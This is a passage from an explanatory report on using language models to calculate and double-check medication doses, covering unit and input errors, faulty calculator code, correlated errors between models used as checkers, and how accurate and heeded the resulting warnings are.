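| 17.6 lb | 17.6, lb | 0.08 mg | No error: the software converts to 8 kg |
| 17.6 lb | 17.6, no unit | None | Yes, it rejects the form |
| 17.6 lb | 17.6, kg | 0.176 mg | No |
| 8 kg today, 6 kg at four months | 6, kg | 0.06 mg | No |

A unit check compares the unit on the form with the units the program accepts. It catches a missing or impossible unit, but it would accept "17.6 kg" in a weight field even if the entry were wrong.

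The software can do better if the model also has to copy, word for word, the passage that contains the weight. It can then find the passage in the notes and reject "kg" because the passage has "lb". This would not catch the outdated weight, because the notes do contain "6 kg". To catch that, the form needs a field for the date of the weight, and the software has to reject dates that are too old for a child of that age. Checking the weight against the child's age, as at Duke, would flag both 17.6 kg and 6 kg in a one-year-old. It would miss a weight that was only slightly out of date, but the resulting dosing error would be small.

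Outdated values are a real problem. In a case from Krohn-Grimberghe's audit, a man's creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit and 2.0 when he came to the emergency department six days later. The question called for the value at his first admission, and GLM-4.7 took the outpatient one. At 51 years old and 49 kg, his kidney clearance by the standard formula is:

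(140 − 51) × 49 ÷ (72 × 2.0) = 30.3 mL per minute

The older value gives a clearance of 60.6. Doctors reduce the doses of many drugs when clearance is low, so the mistake could lead to an overdose. Both visits used the same unit. When told to list the visits in order and use only the first emergency visit or hospital admission, the model chose the right value.

With software checks in place, Zhao and colleagues still counted 468 wrong values and 386 wrong categories on questions that needed one calculator, but only 75 unit conversion errors. Nobody has counted how many unit errors the checks had already stopped, so these figures don't show that unit checks are useless.

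### Errors in the code

A prewritten program can be wrong too. Krohn-Grimberghe checked all 55 calculators in MedCalc-Bench and found more than 20 errors in code that accompanied a paper at a leading AI conference. One calculator multiplied in a unit conversion where it should have divided. The factor for converting patches of fentanyl, a strong opioid, into equivalent morphine was 0.13 instead of 2.4, about 18 times too low. In a score for chronic illness, a programmer misspelled "liver disease" in one place, so the program ran normally and displayed no warning but never counted points for it.

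Written specifications have similar faults. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues checked the formula texts they had prepared for the models and found that 28 of the 55 were wrong or incomplete, including ten from which no one could have worked out the reference answer. They also found that current guidelines had replaced four of the test's calculators, so a tool built from any of those four would reliably give an outdated answer.

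One of the 66 program errors in the study by Zhong and colleagues shows how such a fault gets past a test. GPT-5.5 had written a program that converts doses between steroids. It searches the drug's name for "cortisone" before it searches for "hydrocortisone", and since the longer word contains the shorter one, it treats hydrocortisone as cortisone, a weaker drug. For 162.9 mg of hydrocortisone it gave 4.89 mg of dexamethasone, when the reference answer was 6.03. (With the usual conversion table the exact figure is 6.11. The reference seems to have rounded too early, which is another fault that Krohn-Grimberghe's audit found in this calculator.)

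The eight examples used to test the program presumably included no hydrocortisone. Random examples often miss a fault like this. If it affects one case in ten, the chance that eight random examples all avoid it is:

0.9⁸ = 0.43

Testing one deliberately chosen example for each steroid would have revealed it. Larger collections need testing too. In *AgentMD*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write more than 2,000 risk calculators from the abstracts of medical papers. A sample of 100 passed 91.6% of their tests, which is impressive for automatic work but far too low to justify using an untested calculator on a patient.

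### Testing the tool or checking every answer

Faults in code are at least repeatable, so a program that has passed thorough testing needs testing again only when someone changes it or the guideline changes. A model can make a random slip in any answer, so someone has to check every answer.

*Rapid Design and Deployment of a Pediatric Antibiotic and Sepsis Calculator* (Webb, 2025) describes WebbCalc, a free website for emergency departments. Webb used language models to write the code and launched the site after nine days. The user enters the child's condition, age, weight and allergies, and the site suggests antibiotics with doses, volumes and length of treatment. It also covers fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. This use of language models is sensible because they wrote the code beforehand and do not calculate each child's dose. But the results in the abstract are about 800 page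 views from 500 visitors in a month, with no measure of whether the doses were right. The paper has not been under consideration at the journal since March 2026.

Testing such a site thoroughly would not take long. Suppose it covers 20 conditions, three age bands and three answers about allergies, which makes 180 combinations. A pharmacist could test each at two weights, one where the dose rises with weight and one where it should stop at the maximum. At two minutes each, the 360 tests would take 12 hours. A double check in the Sydney study took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, so 12 hours is equivalent to about 112 double checks, and testing a popular tool would be worth that time within days.

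The test would cover only the code. It can't show that the weight someone enters is the child's current weight in kilograms, so the inputs still need a check every time. A second person would help most by checking those inputs, since repeating the program's multiplication would find nothing.

### Cases the tool does not cover

A fixed tool can handle only the cases its makers foresaw, and in children's medicine many cases are unusual. A child may, for example, have two conditions that call for different adjustments. The library that Ocampo Osorio and colleagues tested had no answer for 660 of the 1,100 questions, so it could score at most 40% on the whole test, whereas a language model can at least attempt every question.

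They propose using a verified program where the library has one, using a program written by the model where it doesn't, and giving no answer where neither is trustworthy. When correct values were supplied, using the library first and the model's programs for the rest raised the smaller model's score from 75.3% to 81.6%. The larger model improved only from 90.5% to 91.1%, because its own programs were already almost perfect on the questions the library covered.

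The third stage is the weak point. On the 660 questions outside the library, the larger model's programs gave a wrong answer 14.6% of the time and no answer only 0.3% of the time, although the model had the right formula and values. A program with a wrong branch usually runs without an error message and returns a number. Refusals therefore have to come from a rule that people set in advance, such as never giving a dose without a verified formula. Whoever receives the number also needs to see whether it came from a tested tool or from code the model just wrote.

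Hospitals can make refusals rarer by adding calculators, and if a model can build 55 of them in half a day, most of the work is in testing them rather than writing the code. A larger library also makes it harder to pick the right calculator. When the questions in *MedCalc-Pro* described a clinical goal without naming the calculators, the system failed to find a suitable one 321 times and selected the wrong one 460 times, compared with 55 unit conversion errors. A correct calculation with the wrong calculator gives a result that looks just as precise as one from the right calculator. When the choice is in doubt, the downside of a refusal is the time a pharmacist spends working out the dose.

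## Whether a second model can act as an independent check

Pharmacists can't calculate by hand every dose that a hospital's calculation tools don't cover. If a language model calculates those doses instead, the hospital needs a way to catch the model's errors, and the cheapest one to try is a second model.

The hospital can get a second answer by asking the same model again, asking a different model, running separate software on freshly obtained inputs, or asking a person. These checks differ in which errors they would share with the first model. Suppose a model proposes 0.8 mg of epinephrine for the 8 kg child instead of 0.08 mg. If it misplaced a decimal point, a second attempt would probably come out right. If it learned the old 0.1 mg/kg rule from its training text, it would probably use that rule again, and a different model trained on much the same text might too. If somebody typed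 the child's weight as 80 kg, any model or program that received the same message would use that weight. Only a check that went back to the scale or the patient's record would have the right one.

### How well models check a colleague's work

The best evidence on models as checkers comes from the second half of Nusrat's medical physics test. Its worksheet checks and result checks use the same 300 calculations, half of which contain a planted error. Of these errors, 58 were wrong formulas or quantities, 44 were missing factors, 34 were arithmetic slips and 14 were unit errors.

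Claude Fable 5.1 and the four models that had calculated almost perfectly each caught at least 96.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations, with or without the worksheet. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 checked only half of the set. Most of the five models' misses in result checks were arguably due to ambiguous questions. In seven cases, the planted error was a correct value for a different quantity, such as the total for a whole course of treatment instead of one session, and the question didn't specify which was wanted. Without those cases, each of the five caught at least 99.3% of the errors.

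Pairs of nurses in Westbrook's 2026 trial caught 77.7% of planted errors, but they did so while preparing medicines, whereas the models received a tidy text with every input correct. The models are also very cheap. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about half a US cent per question, while a double check takes several minutes of a second nurse's time.

The other seven models did worse, especially when they couldn't see the working.

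| Model | Errors caught, worksheet | False alarms, worksheet | Errors caught, result only | False alarms, result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 2% | 99% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 90% | 3% | 95% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83% | 5% | 97% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 42% | 92% | 36% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69% | 61% | 95% | 71% |

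Hiding the working increased false alarms for six of the seven models. For GPT-6 Luna, Mistral Large 3 and the two gpt-oss models, the increase was too large to attribute to chance. Some of these models also caught more errors, but mainly because they flagged more answers overall, whether right or wrong. For gpt-oss-20b, the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate shrank from 77 percentage points to 57. Only Gemma 3 27B clearly got better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, and it still did this poorly.

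This is the reverse of the advice to nurses, which is to calculate the dose without seeing a colleague's answer. That advice assumes that the second person can do the calculation. A model given only the final number has to redo the calculation, and whenever it makes a mistake, it disagrees with a colleague who was right. Nusrat tested this explanation by comparing the colleague's number with the model's own answer to the same question. For five of the seven models, flagging every difference would have raised about as many false alarms as the model did. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 3 raised far more than their miscalculations could explain. Mistral Large 3's false-alarm rate was 85%, whereas flagging every difference would have given 19%.

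A false alarm also does more damage when it comes with a wrong correction, because acting on the correction replaces a right number with a wrong one. The seven models raised 417 false alarms in result checks, and in 380 of them the model did not supply a correct replacement value.

Giving the checking model the worksheet can also make errors harder to catch, because a plausible worksheet can hide an omission. GPT-6 Luna missed 11 of the 44 omitted factors when it was given the worksheet, and none when it was given only the result. Even Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, two of the best models, accepted two worksheets that used the wrong reference temperature, an error of 0.7%, but rejected the same calculations when they were given only the final number.

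### One missing correction

Nusrat then examined the mistake that Claude Sonnet 5.5 made almost every time, leaving out the distance correction. The main test had included this planted error only once, and four of the ten models that saw the result failed to flag it. So Nusrat took 20 new cases and turned each into five tasks: the calculation itself, a faulty worksheet, a faulty result, a correct worksheet and a correct result. Six models did all 100 tasks. The table gives counts out of 20.

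| Model | Own calculations right | Faulty worksheets caught | Faulty results caught | Correct results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 is a clear case of a shared error. It left out the correction in all 20 of its own calculations, so it accepted all 20 faulty results. It also flagged 19 of the 20 correct results and each time proposed the overdose instead. In the main test, the same model caught 99% of planted errors, including every omitted factor in the worksheets, so no one could have predicted from that rate that it would approve this mistake every time.

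GPT-6 Luna's failure is stranger, because it applied the correction in 17 of its own calculations and still accepted 16 of the 20 worksheets that lacked it. Every number in those worksheets followed correctly from the formulas shown. The only sign of the error was a missing step, so a checker that goes through the written steps one by one finds nothing wrong. The nurses in the chemotherapy simulation had a similar weakness when the order itself was wrong.

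Claude Opus 5.5 got all 20 of its own calculations right and caught every faulty worksheet, but it accepted 6 of the 20 faulty results. The kind of priming that affects nurses can't be the whole explanation, because the model also flagged six correct results, and in five of them it dropped the correction and proposed the uncorrected value instead. Something about the checking task made its calculation less reliable, but the test doesn't show what.

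The hospital can avoid this problem by giving the second model the original question, rather than a colleague's number to judge, and having ordinary software compare the two answers. Based on the models' own calculations in this test, Claude Opus 5.5 would have caught all 20 faulty results with no false alarms, and GPT-6 Luna would have caught all 20 with three false alarms. This is closer to what ISMP means by an independent double check, and a program won't misread 0.68 as 0.068, as the second pharmacist did in the interferon case. But the method would have failed with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which would have agreed with every faulty result and disagreed with every correct one.

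These are 20 versions of a single calculation, which Nusrat chose after seeing the main results. They are good evidence of how a model's check can fail, but not of how often it does.

### Why radiotherapy uses separate software and data

Radiotherapy departments have required second calculations since long before language models existed. According to Nusrat, a task group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommends checking every calculation of a machine's output for a patient before treatment. The check should cover the inputs and use a different algorithm and different data. The later *Report of AAPM Task Group 219* covers newer treatments in which the machine varies the beam's intensity, and it still describes an independent dose check as an important part of quality assurance.

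The algorithm should differ because a program repeats its own faults. If the planning software leaves out a distance correction, running it again gives the same wrong answer. The data should differ because even a perfect second program can't correct a wrong input. If someone enters a machine's output in the planning system as 3% higher than it really is, every program that uses this figure will calculate too short a beam time, and patients will get about 3% too little radiation. The programs' results will match, but a check that takes the output from the original measurements would give a different result.

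Such an error affects every patient until somebody measures the beam again. Nusrat cites accident histories that trace major overexposures and similar accidents to faulty calibration, wrong data in planning systems and changes that nobody checked independently. Human review isn't enough on its own. At one institution, physicists reviewing treatment plans missed most of the errors that their review could have detected.

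None of the twelve models in Nusrat's test performed an independent check by radiotherapy's standard, because they all received the inputs as given. A second model that read the child's weight from the first model's form would not meet that standard either. Giving the second model the patient's notes would be better, and having someone read the weight off the scale would be better still.

### How often models make the same mistake

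A second model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong.

In a set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. The link with accuracy is a problem for hospitals, which would naturally choose two of the best models. One pair from different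 companies gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although no public information connects the two models.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. If a test's answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. MedCalc-Bench's answer key had many such errors, which would make accurate models in particular seem to share more mistakes than they do.

In a second experiment, which is closer to checking, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This overstated the weaker models' accuracy, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grading model had made the same error. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the grading model.

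Taking a majority vote among many models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so in most of its errors the vote overruled a model that had the right answer. For a hospital, disagreement between models is therefore more useful as a reason to stop than as something to settle by vote.

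Two models can consistently give the same wrong answer, so their agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, each tended to give that answer repeatedly, so asking again would not have exposed the error. With so few questions, the overlap between the two companies' models could be due to chance.

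Multiple-choice results probably overstate how often two models would agree on a wrong dose. When a question has three wrong options, two models that both answer incorrectly will often pick the same one by chance, but unrelated errors in calculating a dose will almost never give the same number. If two models do agree on a wrong dose, they probably used the same wrong rule or input.

This does happen with calculations. In Nusrat's main test, 47 wrong answers matched the result of leaving out the distance correction and did not match any unrelated mistake. On the same 20 questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 18 of these answers, Mistral Large 3 gave 11, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave 8 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave 6. The matches suggest, but don't prove, that models from four companies share a misconception. A department that used Mistral Large 3 to recalculate Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers might have missed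 about half of these errors.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In a method called N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voting system takes the majority's output. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail on different inputs.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether a missile defence system should launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

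Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, but the programs often failed on the same tests. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs should have failed on 127 tests if their failures were independent, but this happened on 1,255. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults. One shared fault concerned how to tell whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is either 180 degrees or zero, but more than one student allowed for only one of these cases. The fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Two programs can therefore look quite different and still contain the same misconception.

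Knight and Leveson had tested one fairly small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Given these limits, they concluded that separate programs may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, but not that the method is useless.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. The systems used the original specification to generate 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the initial tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Changing the language made almost no difference. According to Shape of Code, at least two programs in each language failed together on 424 to 426 inputs, so these must have been largely the same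 inputs.

Knight and Leveson thought their specification was clear and attributed the shared failures to students misunderstanding the mathematics, while Ron and colleagues trace many of the failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. An ambiguous medication order could also mislead independent checkers. Two people who separately read "over four days" in Betsy Lehman's order as a dose for each day would have agreed with each other.

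Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. More than two thirds of all possible groups of three never failed. Truly independent programs would have reduced failures further, but a reduction of two thirds is worthwhile when the extra programs take few resources.

The gain was smaller in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), where twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all the programs, the vote achieved less than 30% of the improvement expected from independence. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the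 wording of the request. A hospital that wants a second answer should therefore try a different model before rephrasing the question.

### Sixty prescriptions for children

*Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* tested four AI tools as checkers on 60 invented children's prescriptions in August 2025. Thirty prescriptions had no error, 12 had a wrong dose, 8 had a wrong frequency and 10 had a wrong drug. Specialists in each field had reviewed the cases, and the researchers ran them in English and Arabic.

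Microsoft Copilot did best in English, catching 29 of the 30 errors, but it also reported an error in 7 of the 30 correct prescriptions. GPT-5 caught 27 and wrongly flagged 8. GPT-4o caught 22 and wrongly flagged 6, and Google's Gemini wrongly flagged 11. These false-alarm rates, from 20% to 37%, are far above those of the best models in Nusrat's test. These tools were more than a year older, and the task was less clear-cut, since deciding whether a drug suits a child takes more judgement than recalculating a number. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 82% in English to 75% in Arabic.

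The cases were easier than real ones in some respects, because each had complete information and at most one error. The paper cites another study in which cases contained several errors and the models' accuracy ranged from 16% to 51%.

All four tools answered correctly in both languages in 23 of the 60 cases. Their accuracy in the two languages ranged from 73% to 87%, so if their errors had been independent, all eight answers would have been right in only about 9 cases. The errors were therefore concentrated in the same difficult cases, where a second tool was least likely to help. The researchers instead take the 23 as a sign of how little the tools agree. Some overlap was to be expected, because Copilot was running GPT-5 at the time and the calculation counts each tool twice, once in each language. A hospital that bought GPT-5 and Copilot as two separate checkers might not realise how closely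 related they were.

When the English cases were repeated two weeks later, Copilot gave the same response to 90% of them, but Gemini did so for only 70%. A changed answer is a useful warning that a judgement is unreliable, but a tool may also make the same mistake both times.

### Matching the check to the error

A fresh attempt by the same model is enough to catch a random slip. The four best models in Nusrat's test made three tenfold slips in 2,100 answers, or one in 700. If slips were equally likely on every question, both attempts would contain one on only 1 in 490,000 questions (700 × 700).

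That figure is too optimistic, because all three slips occurred in one of the test's 30 types of question. The four models gave 70 answers of this type, so the slip rate there was 3 in 70. The chance that two attempts at such a question both contain a slip is:

(3 ÷ 70)² ≈ 1 in 540

If one question in 30 is of this type, both attempts contain a slip about once in 16,000 questions. That is 30 times more often than the first estimate, but still about 23 times less often than a single attempt contains one. The slips would go undetected only if both attempts also misplaced the decimal point in the same direction. Two Claude models made the same slip, which suggests that some numbers are harder than others even within a type. If so, the real benefit could be smaller.

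When a model makes a systematic error, asking it again helps little, so the second answer has to come from a different source of knowledge. Another model may be enough. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon caught every case that needed the correction Claude Sonnet 5.5 always left out. But the hospital has to test the proposed checker on the calculations the first model gets wrong, because it can't tell from company names or overall scores whether the checker will catch those errors. A program that uses a verified rule is safer, provided its author didn't take the rule from the same outdated guideline.

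Catching a wrong input requires data from a separate source, which a person can collect and a model working only from text cannot. A nurse can weigh the child and read the label on the ampoule. Those two checks should take much less time than repeating the whole calculation, and they can catch errors that would go unnoticed if ten models agreed on an answer based on the same wrong input.

The hospital also has to decide what happens when two answers differ. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals in the Gothenburg area, and any disagreement between them turned the signals red. For most doses, a hospital could similarly withhold the number until a pharmacist has resolved the difference. In a cardiac arrest there is no time for that, so the staff need a dose from a tool tested beforehand.

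## Whether warnings about a model's numbers are accurate enough to be heeded

A pharmacist can look into every disagreement between two answers only if disagreements are rare or most of them matter. Doctors override most dose-range alerts, partly because so few are justified, and people could come to ignore warnings about a language model's numbers for the same reason.

### A check that does no calculation

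The closest equivalent of a dose-range alert is Nusrat's crude range check, which caught 37% of the planted errors and flagged 5% of the correct results. For each type of question and level of difficulty, a program generated 2,000 correct answers. The checker, which used no formula and did no arithmetic, flagged any result below the 51st smallest of these answers or above the 51st largest.

Suppose this checker sees 10,000 results, of which 100 are wrong. It flags 37 of the wrong ones and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones, so the share of its alarms that are real is:

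37 ÷ (37 + 495) ≈ 7%

In the children's hospital that Stultz and colleagues studied, the share was 8%. The match is partly a coincidence, because the hospital's alerts caught a larger proportion of the errors but there were fewer errors to catch.

When a model makes fewer errors, an even smaller share of the checker's alarms is correct. The four best models in Nusrat's test made five real errors in 2,100 answers, or about 24 in 10,000. At that rate, in 10,000 answers the checker would catch about 9 of the 24 errors and flag about 499 correct results, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

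The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that a result is correct. In the first example, 9,468 results pass the check and 63 of them are wrong, so passing lowers the chance of an error only from 1% to 0.67%.

A wider range would help if the aim were to catch only gross errors. If it flagged one correct result in 1,000, it would raise about 10 false alarms in the first example. If it also caught just 10 of the 100 errors, about half its alarms would be real. Nusrat tested only one width, so we don't know how many errors a wider range would catch.

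### Errors inside the usual range

No range check can detect a wrong number that would be normal for another case. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left out a distance correction, which raises the radiation dose by 3 to 6.5%, but the correct dose varies far more than that between patients. Of that model's 38 wrong answers in the main test, 21 were within 5% of the right one. Of the 141 wrong answers from the much weaker gpt-oss-20b, 102 were off by more than 5%, and 19 were more than double the right answer. Range checks are therefore better suited to weak models than to strong ones. The 37% detection rate may overstate how often strong models' errors would be detected, since 85% of the planted errors changed the result by at least 5%.

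The check also works better when the correct answers vary less. The answers to Nusrat's clinical calibration questions vary so little that giving the same number every time would pass 29% of the questions. A range for those answers can be narrow enough to catch nearly any misplaced decimal point. Total doses for children vary much more, so a limit per kilogram works better for them.

Even a dose limit set per kilogram can leave out important facts about the patient. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* tested a model that helped two junior pharmacists review 213 prescriptions. The system compared doses with the ranges in the package insert but had no information about the patient's kidney function or earlier drugs. A dose inside the printed range can be an overdose for someone whose kidneys are failing, and a system like this would not flag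 it.

### How many of a model's alarms would be real

A model that recalculates the number can catch errors inside the range. Nusrat estimated how many of the models' alarms would be real if 1% of calculations were wrong. The table gives the estimates for the five strongest checkers, with a cautious lower bound in brackets.

| Model | Alarms that are real, worksheet shown | Alarms that are real, result only |
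|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% (28%) | 100% (28%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% (12%) | 100% (16%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100% (17%) | 42% (11%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60% (21%) | 34% (15%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% (17%) | 20% (10%) |

For the other seven models, at most 9% of alarms in result checks would be real, and the cautious upper bounds are no higher than 14%. For GPT-6 Luna, 7% would be real, the same as for the checker that does no calculation, although GPT-6 Luna catches far more errors (95% against 37%). When the models can see the worksheet, the share of real alarms rises to 21% for GPT-6 Luna and from 9% to 33% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

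The lower bounds are far below the estimates because the samples were small. A larger test would remove much of this uncertainty at little cost. If GPT-6.1 Sol judged about 400 correct results without a false alarm, and its detection rate stayed the same, the cautious lower bound would rise to 50%. At half a US cent per check, this would cost about $2. If only one calculation in 1,000 were wrong, reaching the same lower bound would take about 4,000 correct results without a false alarm.

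All these estimates come from a test in which half the answers were wrong. We need a different kind of document for evidence on real work.

### Proofreading real radiology reports

Several teams have used language models to proofread radiologists' reports on scans. Most of the errors are in the wording, such as "left" for "right", but some are in numbers or units. In one example, a lesion measures 1.2 cm in the body of the report and 1.2 mm in the conclusion.

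*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 800 real emergency reports from a hospital in Guangzhou, apparently before a senior doctor had reviewed them. The model flagged 207 reports, and two senior radiologists judged 117 of the alarms (56.5%) to be correct. Most of the serious false alarms were suggestions to add findings of little clinical importance. The radiologists thought 17 of the 90 false alarms might still improve the report. The study used stored reports, so it doesn't show how busy radiologists would respond to the alarms.

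Of the model's alarms, 56.5% were real, a far higher share than dose-range alerts usually achieve, but largely because errors were common. The 117 errors it caught amount to 14.6% of the reports, and the true error rate is higher if it missed any. The 90 false alarms came from at most 683 correct reports, a false-alarm rate of at least 13%. At that rate, if only 1% of reports had contained an error, about 7% of the alarms would have been real, even if the model had caught every error.

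The second system worked on reports with far fewer errors. *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a proofreader on 1,000 reports from an American database, leaving out any that doctors had marked as wrong. Physicians then judged every alarm. In the simplest version, OpenAI's o3 read the whole report and looked for errors in a single pass. In the second, a much cheaper model first removed the headers and notes, leaving only the findings and the conclusion. The third also gave o3 a separate pass to re-examine each suspected error.

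| Version | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Model cost per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 12 | 179 | 6.3% | $9.72 |
| Clean-up first | 13 | 151 | 7.9% | $6.85 |
| Clean-up and separate re-check | 14 | 74 | 15.9% | $5.57 |

The extra passes removed more than half of the false alarms and still caught every real error that the simpler versions found. Many of the removed alarms came from reading the reports too literally. For example, one report described the large vessels in the chest as normal and a vein in the abdomen as compressed, and the simpler versions flagged this as a contradiction. The results were less clear in two smaller sets of chest X-ray reports. Three passes produced fewer false alarms than one, but each set had only two real errors.

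Nobody searched the unflagged reports for errors, so the share of errors that the system missed is unknown. Most of its alarms were still false, but it wrongly flagged only about 7.5% of correct reports. That rate is lower than in the Guangzhou study, although alarms in that study were more than three times as likely to be real. The two teams defined errors differently, so these figures don't allow a fair comparison of the systems.

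### Accepting the machine's answer

Someone still has to decide whether each alarm is right. Alert fatigue leads people to dismiss warnings too readily, but they can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated answer and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because no warning came. Failing to act is a particular danger with a range check, since most errors pass it without an alarm.

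*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the clearest test with a language model, a randomised trial from Pakistan. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six invented cases after completing a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. One group was offered the model's normal advice, and the other was offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

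Doctors also let errors through when their only task was to review a draft. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patients. Four of the drafts contained an error. The doctors sent these faulty drafts unchanged 35 to 45% of the time, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that all but one doctor sent at least one faulty reply.

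False alarms can mislead people too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, with and without marks from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 cases as unremarkable without the marks, but only 7 of 30 when the system had wrongly marked something. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. This matters for numerical checks because weaker models usually attach a wrong correction to a false alarm, and junior staff may be the most likely to accept it.

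Experience does not always protect people this well. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Some evidence suggests that people do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion if it came from an AI system than if it came from a colleague, and the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high. Perhaps they felt freer to disagree with software. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because it raised more false alarms. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate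 primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which doctors' notes showed no detectable sign of copying from a chatbot's assessments. This is reassuring about everyday use, but the trial did not test whether doctors would reject deliberately wrong advice.

All these experiments concern diagnosis or written advice, which are harder to check than a multiplication. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, people defer to a machine more when its output is hard to check. A pharmacist who can see the child's weight, the dosing rule and the strength of the solution may resist a wrong dose better than these doctors resisted a wrong diagnosis. The same review reports that explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice.

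### Whether rarer errors make people less watchful

In these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than a good model's calculations are. It was wrong in half the cases in the Pakistani trial, 12 of 40 in the mammography experiment and 4 of 18 in the message study. A nurse who uses 20 calculations a day from a model that makes one error in 700 would see an error about every five weeks.

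There are good reasons to expect people to check less carefully when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) discusses the prevalence effect, a bias that makes people miss things more often when those things are rare. Having several people check does not remove the effect, because reviewers who all see few errors can develop the same bias and miss the same errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI tools described checking less when they were in a hurry, when they thought little was at stake or when they trusted the AI. A long run of correct answers gives people a reason to trust it.

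People miss many errors even when errors are common. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. About a quarter of these ratings contained a planted error. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If only 1% of the ratings contained errors and the experts caught and objected at the same rates, about 4% of their objections would be justified, a smaller share than for the checker that does no calculation. Judging a teaching video is much more subjective than checking a dose, so this result mainly shows that human review can have the same problem with false alarms as software.

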